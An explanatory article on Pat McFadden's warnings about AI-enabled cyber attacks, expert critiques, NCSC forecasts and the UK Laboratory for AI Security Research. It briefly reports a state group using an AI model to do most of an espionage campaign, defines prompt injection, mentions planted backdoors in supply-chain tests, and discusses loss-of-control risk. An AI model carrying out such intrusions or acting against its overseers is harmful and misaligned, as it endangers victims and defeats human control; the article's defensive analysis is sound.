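# Pat McFadden on AI security and the UK Laboratory for AI Security Research

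## What McFadden said about AI and cyber attacks

Pat McFadden, a British Labour politician, was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025. This senior ministerial post in the UK Cabinet Office then included responsibility for national security. On 25 November 2024 McFadden told a NATO conference in London that hostile states would use artificial intelligence (AI) in cyber attacks, and announced a research partnership to study the danger, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). "AI security" covers both protecting AI systems from attack and protecting people and other systems from attacks that use AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the laboratory's mission as mitigating risks "to and from AI". McFadden's warnings have dealt almost entirely with attacks that use AI.

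McFadden was born in Paisley in 1965. He entered politics as an adviser, writing speeches and working on policy for the Labour leader John Smith. He then worked for Tony Blair, finally as the prime minister's political secretary from 2002 to 2005. He has been MP for Wolverhampton South East since 2005. He held a junior post in the Cabinet Office under Blair, and under Gordon Brown he was minister for employment relations and then a minister of state for business. Jeremy Corbyn dismissed him from the front bench in 2016. Keir Starmer brought him back in 2020 and appointed him to the cabinet in 2024. McFadden has been Work and Pensions Secretary since 5 September 2025, and Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor as prime minister, reappointed him on 20 July 2026.

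### Why the speech fell to the Chancellor of the Duchy

The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster is responsible for an estate belonging to the monarch and, as the Duchy of Lancaster explains, is accountable for its affairs to the sovereign personally and not to Parliament. The estate takes up little of the Chancellor's time. Prime ministers use the post to bring a trusted colleague into the cabinet without a department to run, and they assign the holder whatever work they want done. Starmer gave McFadden responsibility for national security, resilience, cyber security and threats from hostile states, so a speech to a cyber defence conference fell within his role.

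McFadden's authority behind the speech was more limited than the list suggests. On 14 July 2025, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked him who came after the prime minister in overall charge of national security. McFadden answered that several ministers shared the work, and that the Cabinet Office had "a co-ordinating role" and no programme money of its own (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Part of the cyber brief had already moved elsewhere. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security* records that McFadden told the Commons in June that responsibility for the security of government and public sector systems would sit with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

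### The NATO speech of November 2024

In *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference* (2024), given at Lancaster House, McFadden began with the founding of NATO and then turned to Ukraine, where he said the war had a second front in cyberspace. He said Russia had attacked the electricity grid, airports and other critical national infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health and telecoms whose failure would seriously harm a country. It had cut off mobile networks for millions of people at a time and had sometimes disabled the air raid warnings in Kyiv. Russian hackers had also searched Ukrainian networks for military information.

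McFadden next said that, with a cyber attack, "Russia can turn off the lights for millions of people". He had not yet mentioned AI. He had just observed that cyberwar, as well as military power, can be "destabilising and debilitating", and he went on to say that Russia can shut down power grids, calling this "the hidden war Russia is waging in Ukraine". His claim was about what Russia is able to do, with Ukraine as the example. He did not say that Russia was about to black out Britain. A few lines later, however, he said that Russia had targeted British media, telecoms, political institutions and energy infrastructure, without describing what any of those attacks had achieved, and a listener could easily have connected the two statements.

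McFadden then described three kinds of attacker. The first was the Russian state. The UK and its partners had recently exposed Unit 29155, a Russian military unit that had targeted government services, finance, transport, energy and healthcare in NATO countries. When a government publicly names who carried out a cyber attack, this is called attribution. The second was hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause, such as those who attacked a water plant in Texas. The third was criminal gangs that the Kremlin does not directly control but leaves alone so long as they do not work against its interests. McFadden said these gangs had lately targeted South Korea because it was monitoring the movement of North Korean troops to Kursk. He also said groups aligned with the Russian state had taken responsibility for at least nine attacks on NATO members, "of varying severity". That figure is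 uncertain because it relies on the groups' own claims, and hackers have an incentive to exaggerate.

McFadden said far less about other countries. He named China, North Korea and Iran together as the source of some of the biggest threats. He then added one sentence about Iran, on hackers linked to its Revolutionary Guard who had pursued officials, journalists and lobbyists in Britain, but said nothing more about China.

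### The argument about AI

AI was the first of three areas in which McFadden wanted better collective defences. He said the technology had "immense potential to improve the world", but that its full impact was still unknown. He warned that adversaries were looking at how to use it on "the physical and cyber battlefield" and would not hesitate to do so. In 2023 the United States publicly called out North Korea for attempting to use AI to develop malware (hostile software) faster and to scan for weaknesses it could exploit. McFadden said North Korea was the first state to try this, "but it won't be the last". He concluded that the allies had to stay one step ahead in a "new AI arms race".

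Only the North Korean step is backed by any evidence, a statement by Anne Neuberger, then the US deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. She said the United States had observed North Korean and other actors "try to use AI models to help accelerate writing malicious software" and to find systems to exploit (The Korea Times, 2023). According to VentureBeat's *North Korea experiments with AI in cyber warfare*, this appeared to be the first time a US official had publicly confirmed the use of AI in cyber warfare.

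McFadden's version was fair on the main point, because he, like Neuberger, spoke of an attempt. But Neuberger had also mentioned other states and, in VentureBeat's wording, criminals. North Korea was therefore the first country to be named, but not necessarily the first to try. Neuberger described a practice without connecting AI to any particular attack or damage, so the remark was not an attribution in the usual sense.

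"Arms race" ordinarily means that two sides build up their weapons in response to each other. A government trying to write malware more quickly does not fit that description well, and McFadden did not say who the opponent in the race was. He also did not claim in this passage that Russia had used AI in any of the attacks he had just described. His practical conclusion does not depend on the phrase. If nobody knows how a technology will affect security, and hostile states are trying it out, that is reason enough to pay some researchers to find out.

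McFadden set out these responses:

1. NATO should adapt to AI. To this end he announced LASR, with £8.2 million of government money.
2. The allies should strengthen their collective cyber security. Britain would go on exposing attackers and imposing sanctions on them, and a new incident response project would send public and private expertise to countries whose critical national infrastructure had come under attack.
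3. Britain should improve its defences at home. Businesses and other organisations had to "lock their own digital doors", as Ukrainian industry had done, and McFadden promised to tell British companies so in person within days.

Only the first of these is about AI. The AI passage, including the part about the laboratory, takes up roughly 270 of the speech's 1,750 or so words, or about 15 per cent. The material on Russia is well over twice as long. The laboratory's publicity gives a different impression. The launch notice from LASR (2024) joins lines that were separate in the published text, so that "Cyberwar is now a daily reality" leads directly into AI and the arms race. In the speech at Lancaster House, that line ended a long passage about Russia and a short one about Iran.

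### The CyberUK speech of May 2025

McFadden returned to the subject on 7 May 2025 at CyberUK, the government's cyber security conference, in Manchester. In the previous three weeks, attackers had hit the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods, and M&S was still unable to take online clothing orders, as Reuters reported in *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says*. McFadden (2025), in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, called the attacks "serious organised crime" and likened them to a protection racket. He said they should be a wake-up call for government as much as for business. He did not suggest that AI had played any part in the attacks, and the companies had given no details of them.

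To show that the threat was growing, McFadden cited figures from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on cyber threats and handles serious incidents. It is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber agency. In the previous year the NCSC had received almost 2,000 reports of attacks. It judged 90 of them significant and put 12 in the most severe group, three times as many as the year before, though tripling is less striking when the total is only 12. More importantly, the figures cover attacks of every kind, so they don't show whether AI contributed to the increase. McFadden also admitted that the government's own new computer systems sat on top of old ones, and that he could not promise they were "bombproof".

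McFadden went further on AI than he had in November, when he said adversaries were "looking at how to use AI". He now said a newly declassified intelligence assessment showed that AI would make cyber attacks more frequent and more intense over the next few years. This claim was firmer and better sourced, though still a forecast. The accompanying report predicted that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Warns Retail Attacks Must Serve as a "Wake-up Call"*. Reuters paraphrased McFadden as predicting a rise in the number and "sophistication" of attacks, which is slightly different because an attack can do more harm without being more sophisticated.

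McFadden had passed over China at Lancaster House, but he gave it its own section in this speech. He said it was "well on its way to becoming a cyber superpower", with the sophistication, scale and seriousness to match, and was among the world leaders in AI. At the same conference, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, called Chinese activity a cause for "profound and profuse concern", The Record reported in *Britain warns that China is becoming a 'cyber superpower'*. McFadden did not accuse China of any specific operation or claim that Chinese hackers were using AI. He concluded that Britain could not disengage from the world's second largest economy, so it should trade with China where that served British interests and "robustly defend" its own networks.

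He also discussed states that hire or shelter criminals. North Korea was thought to have stolen $1.34 billion in cryptocurrency in the previous year, and McFadden placed its activity in a "grey area" between government and crime. That July, he told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that criminal groups linked to a state do not always act on its orders. This makes attribution harder, because a government may be able to identify the gang but not show that another government directed it.

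The largest difference from the NATO speech, reflected in the title, was that McFadden wanted his audience to think of cyber security as an industry. Britain had more than 2,000 firms in the field, with an estimated 67,000 jobs and over £13 billion in revenue, and was already the third largest exporter of cyber security products and services. He compared the opportunity to the one Lloyd's of London had once found in insuring the world's shipping. This is somewhat awkward, because on McFadden's account the growing threat is also the growing market. That does not make his warning false, but McFadden was also promoting an industry. The rest of the speech covered policy, mainly new money for LASR and the coming Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

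### The attack on McFadden's own department

In late November 2026 hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which McFadden now ran. The department took its online services for pensions and benefits offline as a precaution, but payments continued. At first McFadden would not discuss the cause. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I can't say more at this stage about what caused it."

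Within days, McFadden gave MPs more detail about the attack on his department. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reported on 1 December that he had told them the department considered the attack malicious and deliberate, and believed AI tools had enabled it. He had not connected AI with a particular attack on Britain in either of his two earlier speeches.

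The public evidence that AI was used in the attack is thin so far. Burnham told a committee of MPs that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, then confirmed it outright later in the same answer. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested it. As Martin noted, the government has not named a suspect or said which agency reached the judgement. It also has not explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the intrusion by itself. Inferring AI use from speed is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the inference until the government publishes more.

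McFadden had discussed a similar case in July 2025, when the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked him whether a health secretary would be at fault if a cyber attack brought down NHS computers. He replied that the attacker would be at fault. In the same session he conceded that the government had "a lot of old legacy systems" that were "carrying risk". The urgent investigation that Burnham has ordered will need to determine whether such systems played any part in the 2026 attack.

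### Misuse and loss of control

McFadden has warned only about misuse, in which soldiers, spies, hacktivists or criminals use AI against other people. Loss of control is a separate risk, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. The House of Lords Library notes that the current and previous governments have acknowledged this risk, and quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, as saying that many experts take it seriously. Burnham, the prime minister, went further on 30 November 2026. He warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling, and called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*).

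McFadden is not known to have addressed the matter. He did not raise it at Lancaster House or in Manchester. When members of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy questioned him about AI in July 2025, they asked about investment, British ownership and public data. The nearest he came was a remark that Starmer wanted to make the most of AI "while caring for security and safety dimensions", which is too general to infer anything from. Nor can we infer anything from his silence, since his subject was cyber security, AI policy belonged mainly to another department, and he may never have been asked.

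## How the warnings compare with expert criticism and incident records

Specialists in cyber conflict criticised the NATO speech almost immediately, mostly for its claim that Russia can turn off the lights for millions of people with a cyber attack. The Record's *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities* collected the reactions. Kevin Riehle, a lecturer at Brunel University London and a former US counterintelligence analyst, called the speech "ridiculous". Three researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, explained their objections at more length.

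### The blackout claim

Jamie MacColl said the claim was "not grounded in reality" and probably came from a misunderstanding of what offensive cyber operations can achieve. His colleague Louise Marie Hurel objected to the picture of a "one-click, nationwide shutdown". James Sullivan, who directs RUSI's cyber research, was more concerned that a "Hollywood scenario" leaves out the harm from cyber incidents over the past decade, which he said had been "gradual and insidious".

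MacColl and Hurel also argued that such language helps Russia. MacColl said that Russian intelligence uses cyber operations to spread panic and weaken a society's resilience, and that a minister who exaggerates the danger contributes to this. But he suggested in Computer Weekly's *Russian threat actors poised to cripple power grid, UK warns* that McFadden used this tone because he wanted to stir NATO allies who take the Russian threat less seriously.

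Sullivan's objection would hold even if Russia could black out a whole country, because the slower harms would still need attention. The argument that such speeches help Russia is plausible, but it depends on how the public reacts to them, and neither researcher offered evidence of that. MacColl's factual objection is harder to judge, since McFadden never said how long a blackout would last. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) acknowledges that cyber attacks have disabled power grids in Ukraine, but says Russia has put crucial infrastructure out of action only for short periods, without the total collapse some people feared. The disagreement is therefore about how widespread and how long the outages would be.

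RUSI's staff did not all agree. Dan Marks, who studies energy security there, said of the warning, "I don't think it's hyperbole", in RUSI's *‘Russia can turn the lights off’* (2024). But he also described the British grid as "pretty resilient" and designed to cope with threats. His view deserves particular weight because he works on energy and distinguished Russia's ability to do damage from its ability to cause a national blackout.

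Later evidence partly supports McFadden. In June 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said hostile states were "prepositioning" in British critical infrastructure, which means breaking in now and keeping a foothold to use later. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), Horne said these footholds could allow "mass disruption in a time of conflict". But his clearest example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, and he was describing what might happen in a war. His remarks therefore do not answer the critics' objection to the scenario of a sudden peacetime blackout.

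The Record raised a separate problem with the 2024 speech, in which McFadden called criminals and hacktivists Russia's "unofficial army" but then said the Kremlin did not directly control some of the gangs. His Conservative predecessor, Oliver Dowden, had caused similar confusion in 2023 when he called ransomware gangs "Wagner-like cyber groups", comparing them to a mercenary force.

### What the newspapers reported and what McFadden said

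Chatham House partly defended McFadden, pointing out that he had made the remark while discussing Russia's war on Ukraine, not as an isolated warning about Britain. It could not tell whether he had changed the speech in response to criticism or the press had misreported it.

The advance extracts strongly suggest that McFadden did not add the reference to Ukraine afterwards to calm his critics. Forces News' *Russia prepared to launch cyber attacks on UK and other Nato members* printed the blackout passage before the speech, and the passage already ended with the sentence "This is the hidden war Russia is waging with Ukraine." The delivered version has almost the same words in the same order.

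A newspaper story that EMEA Tribune reposted as *Putin ready to cripple Britain in cyber war* shows how the meaning changed. The story quotes the lines about the lights and the power grids but stops before the sentence about Ukraine. Its opening paragraphs say that Russia is ready to launch a wave of attacks on Britain, and that McFadden would warn of an "imminent risk" to British infrastructure. The word "imminent" comes from the reporter's paraphrase and is not in the delivered speech. McFadden's office may have encouraged that reading when it briefed journalists, but the quotations do not support it.

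McFadden softened the text slightly when he delivered the speech. He dropped "exceptionally" from the extracts' description of Russia as "exceptionally aggressive and reckless in the cyber realm", and shortened the warning that hacktivists could "wreak havoc on our networks" to "could wreak havoc". These edits don't change the claim that MacColl disputed, which is about what Russia can do anywhere.

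Chatham House defended McFadden on this point but criticised doomsday language in general. It traced the habit to American talk of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" in the early 1990s and noted that none of the predictions of widespread collapse had come true. It argued that frightening language draws attention away from ransomware, espionage and attacks through suppliers, while many organisations still lack basic protections. This is a good argument about priorities but weaker as a forecast, because attackers' abilities may change, and Chatham House itself said that cyber attacks were no substitute for conventional military power "at least not yet".

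### The evidence about North Korea

The four critics' objections count against McFadden's account of Russia's power. None of them mentioned AI, so their objections don't apply to his warning about it. In Computer Weekly's report, the only outside comment on AI came from Spencer Starkey, an executive at SonicWall, who agreed that attackers could exploit AI and recommended using it against them. SonicWall sells cyber defences, so his agreement is weak evidence.

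McFadden's one example of a state using AI was North Korea, and it goes back to a press briefing that Anne Neuberger gave from Singapore. Digital Watch's *US official* dates the briefing to 18 October 2023. The State Department transcript, which IEU Monitoring republished, shows that Neuberger was answering a question, not making a planned announcement. Her opening remarks were about cybercrime and the digital economy. Late in the session, a reporter from the German newspaper Handelsblatt asked what AI activity she saw in North Korea, how active the country was and how AI might increase the threat. Neuberger answered with one sentence about North Korean "and other nation-state and criminal actors" trying to use AI models, then turned to American programmes for defence.

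The Korea Times printed the phrase without its second "and", as "nation-state criminal actors", which suggests that all the attackers worked for governments. In the transcript, states and criminals are separate groups. Neuberger did not answer when asked how active North Korea was, and nothing she said shows that any attempt worked.

Neuberger also said that defence should stay "one step ahead" of offence, and McFadden used the same phrase about the "AI arms race". She was talking about defenders and attackers of any kind, while McFadden made it sound more like a contest between countries.

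McFadden could have cited better evidence. In February 2024, nine months before the speech, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. His prediction that North Korea would not be the last had therefore already come true when he made it. However, the tasks the companies described were mundane, and the models gave the groups little they could not have got elsewhere.

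### What the NCSC predicted in 2025

In Manchester, McFadden cited the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, which draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It updates an NCSC assessment from January 2024, which McFadden could also have cited at Lancaster House.

The NCSC uses a fixed vocabulary for probability, which the British intelligence community shares. Each term stands for a range, so that "likely" means the same thing to the analyst and the minister. The main predictions run from nearly sure to nearly ruled out:

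| Term | Approximate range | What the NCSC predicted for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will further shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks that exploit it |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
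| Unlikely | 25–35% | Someone will develop advanced attacks that run from start to finish without people |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence |

The prediction about timing concerns how quickly attackers can exploit a newly disclosed software flaw. When a software maker discloses a flaw and issues a fix, attackers can study the flaw, write code to exploit it and target anyone who has not yet installed the fix. By 2025 the time between disclosure and attack had already shrunk to days. AI speeds up the attackers' work, but an organisation with old or complicated systems may still need weeks to test and install an update.

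The NCSC calls the result a "digital divide". Organisations that update quickly and use AI in their own defence can keep pace, while a large proportion of systems will fall behind and become easier targets. McFadden admitted in Manchester that new government systems sat on top of old ones, which suggests that parts of the state are among those falling behind.

The NCSC thought attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, look for flaws, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. AI makes these familiar activities quicker or cheaper. The NCSC expected that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations, which would still need skilled people.

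McFadden's summary in Manchester accurately followed the assessment's first judgement, but he left out the finding that AI would mostly improve old methods. That finding is less dramatic but more useful to a company deciding what to do, because it means known protections still work. Outsiders can compare the assessment's predictions with what has happened since, although they cannot check the intelligence behind it.

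### The newer forecasts

The NCSC has since extended its forecast by a year, with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) examining current trends and projecting them to 2028. In June 2026 Horne reported a new judgement that it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI tools by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in ageing technology across critical national infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) gives this as "likely", a clearly lower probability on the NCSC's scale. The Record quotes "highly likely" directly, so that wording is safer to use.

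The 2025 assessment described an increased threat to infrastructure. The 2026 judgement is easier to prove wrong because it predicts a particular kind of attack by a particular date. In both, attackers target flaws that defenders already know about.

By November the agency's language was more urgent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Horne said the danger arose because attackers could now find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a far larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but thinks it unlikely to change fundamentally what hostile actors want.

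Officials pointed to the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. Some large companies were repairing hundreds in a single update, and the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These figures show that AI and people together are finding many more flaws, but not that criminals or spies are finding them first. Each repair also removes an opportunity for attackers once users install it. As Martin noted, experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, so the NCSC was warning of a threat that incident records did not yet show.

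### What AI systems can do, and what states have done with them

Tests of AI models provide a different kind of evidence. In April 2026 Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that AI was already automating attacks. He cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems during testing (Jarvis 2026, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Human experts and automated tools had missed some critical ones for more than two decades.

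The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, also examined Mythos and found it more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). But the institute had deliberately simplified its test networks, which had no security team defending them, no monitoring tools and no risk that the model would be detected. The result shows that Mythos could attack weak systems well, but not how it would do against a well-defended bank or power company.

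That limitation has become less reassuring as the technology has improved. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes "rapid progress" on realistic attack scenarios by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. AISI and the NCSC also describe how defenders can use the same abilities, for instance to harden their systems, so a test of offensive skill cannot show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

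Evidence that states use AI in cyber operations has also grown. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign went well beyond the attempts Neuberger described. It also fits the NCSC's forecast that people would stay involved, though their share of the work was already small.

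Unlike the victim, the AI company in such a case has a record of what the attackers asked its model to do. But it cannot see what they do with models they run on their own computers. Some states may prefer to build their own models. The Record described leaked Chinese technical documents that set out plans for AI systems able to move through defended networks undetected. The documents are evidence of intent but do not establish that such a system works.

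### The incident figures

The NCSC's annual count of nationally significant incidents roughly doubled before the most capable of these models existed. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the agency handled 429 incidents in the 12 months to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. AI progress over the following months did not obviously raise the rate. In April 2026 Horne said the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, much as it had been in October 2025.

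Horne said that most of the nationally significant incidents now came "directly or indirectly from nation states", whereas criminals had previously been responsible for more of them. He singled out China, Russia and Iran. This supports the warning about hostile governments, and it suggests that McFadden's brief treatment of China at Lancaster House left out a large part of the problem.

In a June lecture hosted by RUSI, Horne gave a separate figure for critical national infrastructure. He said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and believed state actors were behind about 75 per cent of them. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) dates these incidents to January to May 2026, while RUSI says they cover the year to May.

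Horne was describing a 12-month period. Newswav's *UK infrastructure being targeted by hostile states, GCHQ cyber chief warns* quotes him as saying "Between June last year and this May", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) gives the same dates. Giving the period as five months is a large mistake, since 200 incidents in five months would mean about 480 a year. Computer Weekly's headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, but Horne's figure of 75% implies about 150.

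The infrastructure figure and the 204 nationally significant incidents cover different periods. The infrastructure figure counts incidents by what they affected, while the 204 were counted by how serious they were. Some incidents probably belong to both groups, so adding the two figures would count those twice.

Counts like these are reasonably good evidence of who is attacking. Investigators can compare the servers, malware and choice of victims in one incident with those in earlier ones, and the NCSC can add secret intelligence. But the totals cover only incidents that someone detected and the NCSC handled. A rise may mean that there were more attacks, or that victims and investigators noticed more of them.

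Incident records are much poorer evidence about AI. An attacker may use a model to choose a victim, write a convincing email or improve some malware, but the victim sees only the email or the malware, which a skilled person could have produced without AI. Investigators may suspect AI when an attack moves unusually fast, as the government did after the November 2026 attack on McFadden's department, but ordinary automated tools are fast too. The attackers' own computers or an AI company's records would provide stronger proof, but investigators would still have to work out whether the attack would have failed, or never have happened, without AI.

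## What the Laboratory for AI Security Research has done

Since the NATO speech, LASR has funded doctoral students and researchers, signed up the American technology company Cisco and run several short programmes for small firms. Much less is public about what its researchers have found.

### Who runs LASR

Plexal, the innovation company in the partnership, quoted McFadden as telling the NATO conference that Britain was launching the laboratory "at the University of Oxford". LASR's launch notice quoted the same passage but replaced the mention of Oxford with an ellipsis. The university claimed only "a lead role", in collaboration with the government and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

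Later events support the description of LASR as a partnership. Oxford supplies doctoral students and policy research, the Turing has its own team, and Plexal works with companies from a shared workspace in Stratford, east London, which Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* calls the LASR Hub. LASR is closer to a funding programme that several institutions carry out than to a laboratory in the usual sense.

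The Foreign Office leads LASR, so McFadden had announced another department's programme. In *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, a written parliamentary answer, Foreign Office minister Doughty (2024) said that LASR was a programme of the Integrated Security Fund, which several departments share. GCHQ, the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are also partners, and *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* adds the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

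Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes the jobs of the partners outside government. Five Oxford departments would train an initial group of ten doctoral students, while the university's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studied AI supply chains and how well prepared countries are. The Turing would look for weaknesses in AI models, ways to detect interference with them and safeguards against misuse. Queen's University Belfast was already working on AI systems that detect malware, which attackers try to fool by altering their malware, and on formal methods for checking the AI models in autonomous vehicles. Plexal's job was to bring in companies and help turn research into products.

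### Public money and private money

The government started LASR with £8.22 million. Oxford called this a "catalytic funding model", in which the government pays first and expects its money to attract "substantial industry participation". That could mean cash, staff time or equipment. Early in 2025, LASR's *Open Call for Sponsorship* invited interested companies to come forward by 31 March.

At CyberUK that May, McFadden announced that Cisco had become the first technology company to join. He also promised LASR an extra £7 million "over the next financial year", which could mean the year that had begun a month earlier or the one starting in April 2026. Added to the original sum, this makes about £15.2 million. No later figure appears to be public.

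In the same speech McFadden gave the fullest account so far of what the money had paid for. He said that in less than six months LASR had funded ten PhDs at Oxford, nine in-house researchers at the Turing and research at eight other universities, including Queen's and Lancaster. LASR evidently started quickly, but these figures cover people and places rather than research results. A doctorate usually takes three or four years, so most of the ten students will still be working on theirs.

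It is hard to tell whether the catalytic model has worked. Cisco's *Strengthening AI Security* promised help with research, knowledge sharing and "practical solutions" but gave no monetary value, and no total for private investment in LASR appears to be public. Even a large total would not show that the model had worked, because Cisco sells security products and might have paid for similar research anyway. The government would need to show that its own money had led companies to spend more, or to work on problems they would have neglected. More than a year after the launch, Cisco was still the only company that Plexal named as a sponsor of LASR's latest programme for small firms.

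McFadden also said that Cisco and its partners would build a demonstrator in the North West of England to show how scientists and entrepreneurs could manage AI risks together. LASR described these demonstrator projects as future work.

### The programmes for small firms

LASR Validate opened to applications that December (LASR, 2024) and accepted six British firms. One of them, Fendr, builds tools that monitor what staff put into AI systems. Its founders had seen sensitive code leak into a language model. eCora seals software in a container so that it can run on an untrusted computer without anyone seeing inside. Syncrosis tries to block malicious inputs such as prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text that an AI system will read. Pytilia's product learns from human analysts to reduce false alarms. LASR's descriptions of these products read like the firms' own marketing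 and include no test results.

The second programme dealt with AI agents. It lasted ten weeks and offered firms funding, mentoring and access to tools, as Plexal explained when it invited applications. LASR (2025) set three problems:

1. Agents need a safe way to find and recognise each other. A web browser looks up a site's address through one system, DNS, and uses another, HTTPS, to check that it has reached the real site. LASR wanted an equivalent for agents, so that a hostile agent could not pass itself off as a trusted one.
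2. Many agents look up an organisation's documents before they act. They should retrieve only what they have permission to see, and nobody should be able to tamper with the documents or watch the agent process them.
3. The platforms that agents run on, including their shared memory and login systems, need protection of their own. An agent should have no more access than its task requires.

The first of these problems drew on Cisco's own "Internet of Agents" project. Cisco knows a great deal about networks, so its advice is worth having, but it is also a supplier, and it was helping to choose which problems public money would be spent on solving.

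The third programme, in 2026, concerned supply chains. Most organisations take an AI model that somebody else has trained and add their own data and software, so a fault or hidden backdoor in the original can spread to everyone who uses it. LASR's *AI Supply Chain Security* suggested projects such as developing digital signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered a model, or running a trial in which researchers plant a backdoor to see whether detection tools catch it. It focused particularly on AI on sensors, drones and industrial equipment, which attackers may be able to reach physically and operators may struggle to update.

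Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* named the three firms chosen: Secure Agentics, Tikos Technologies and Mind Foundry, which grew out of Oxford. They had eight weeks, from 23 February to 17 April, and finished with a demonstration to Cisco and LASR. That may be long enough to build a prototype, but it is too short to show that a product would protect a power station for years. Plexal published the announcement at the start of the programme, so it could not report whether the prototypes worked.

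### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

McFadden introduced LASR as a response to attacks that use AI, but its public programmes mostly address attacks on the AI systems that Britain uses.

*AI Cybersecurity*, from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), calls these two problems "AI enabled threats" and "security of AI", and adds a third category, "AI for security", which means using AI to defend other systems. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists three research areas: AI supply chains, agents, and the computing, networks and access controls that AI depends on. All three belong mainly under security of AI. In Manchester, McFadden summed up LASR's purpose as research into "how AI can protect our national security", which is closer to AI for security.

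The choice of research areas is still reasonable, because every hospital or ministry that adopts AI gives attackers a new target. But securing AI agents will do little to protect an organisation whose weak point is an old system with no AI in it, and the NCSC expects attackers to use AI against such systems. LASR's public work therefore addresses only part of the threat McFadden described when he introduced the lab.

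A separate review suggests that LASR is at least working on under-researched problems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked researchers at Lancaster to look for gaps in the academic literature on AI security. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* reports that they identified more than 9,100 sources published since 2020 and found five areas that needed more work. Two of these, the infrastructure beneath AI systems and the origins of data and models, closely match LASR's areas. A third, the integrity of data, overlaps with its supply chain work. The other two, risks involving end users and the safe disposal of old AI systems, do not appear among LASR's three headings. The researchers also found significant gaps in work on agents.

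The review does not evaluate LASR, and Lancaster is one of the universities LASR has funded. The accounts LASR and its partners have published describe plans, people and events, and none includes an independent assessment of results.

### What the open research has found

Outsiders will probably never see much of the research. Doughty told Parliament in December 2024 that "most of LASR's work will be classified", and The Alan Turing Institute lists "intelligence agencies" among the partners. A shortage of public papers is therefore weak evidence that LASR has achieved little, though the secrecy does not show that it has succeeded. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ and can examine secret material, would be better placed to judge.

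Even open research is difficult to credit to LASR. LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams write papers on AI safety, is sometimes confused with it but is unrelated. Papers by the Turing's security researchers are a better guide to the kind of work LASR supports, although LASR did not necessarily fund them. Two papers from 2025 deal with problems that LASR has since set for small firms.

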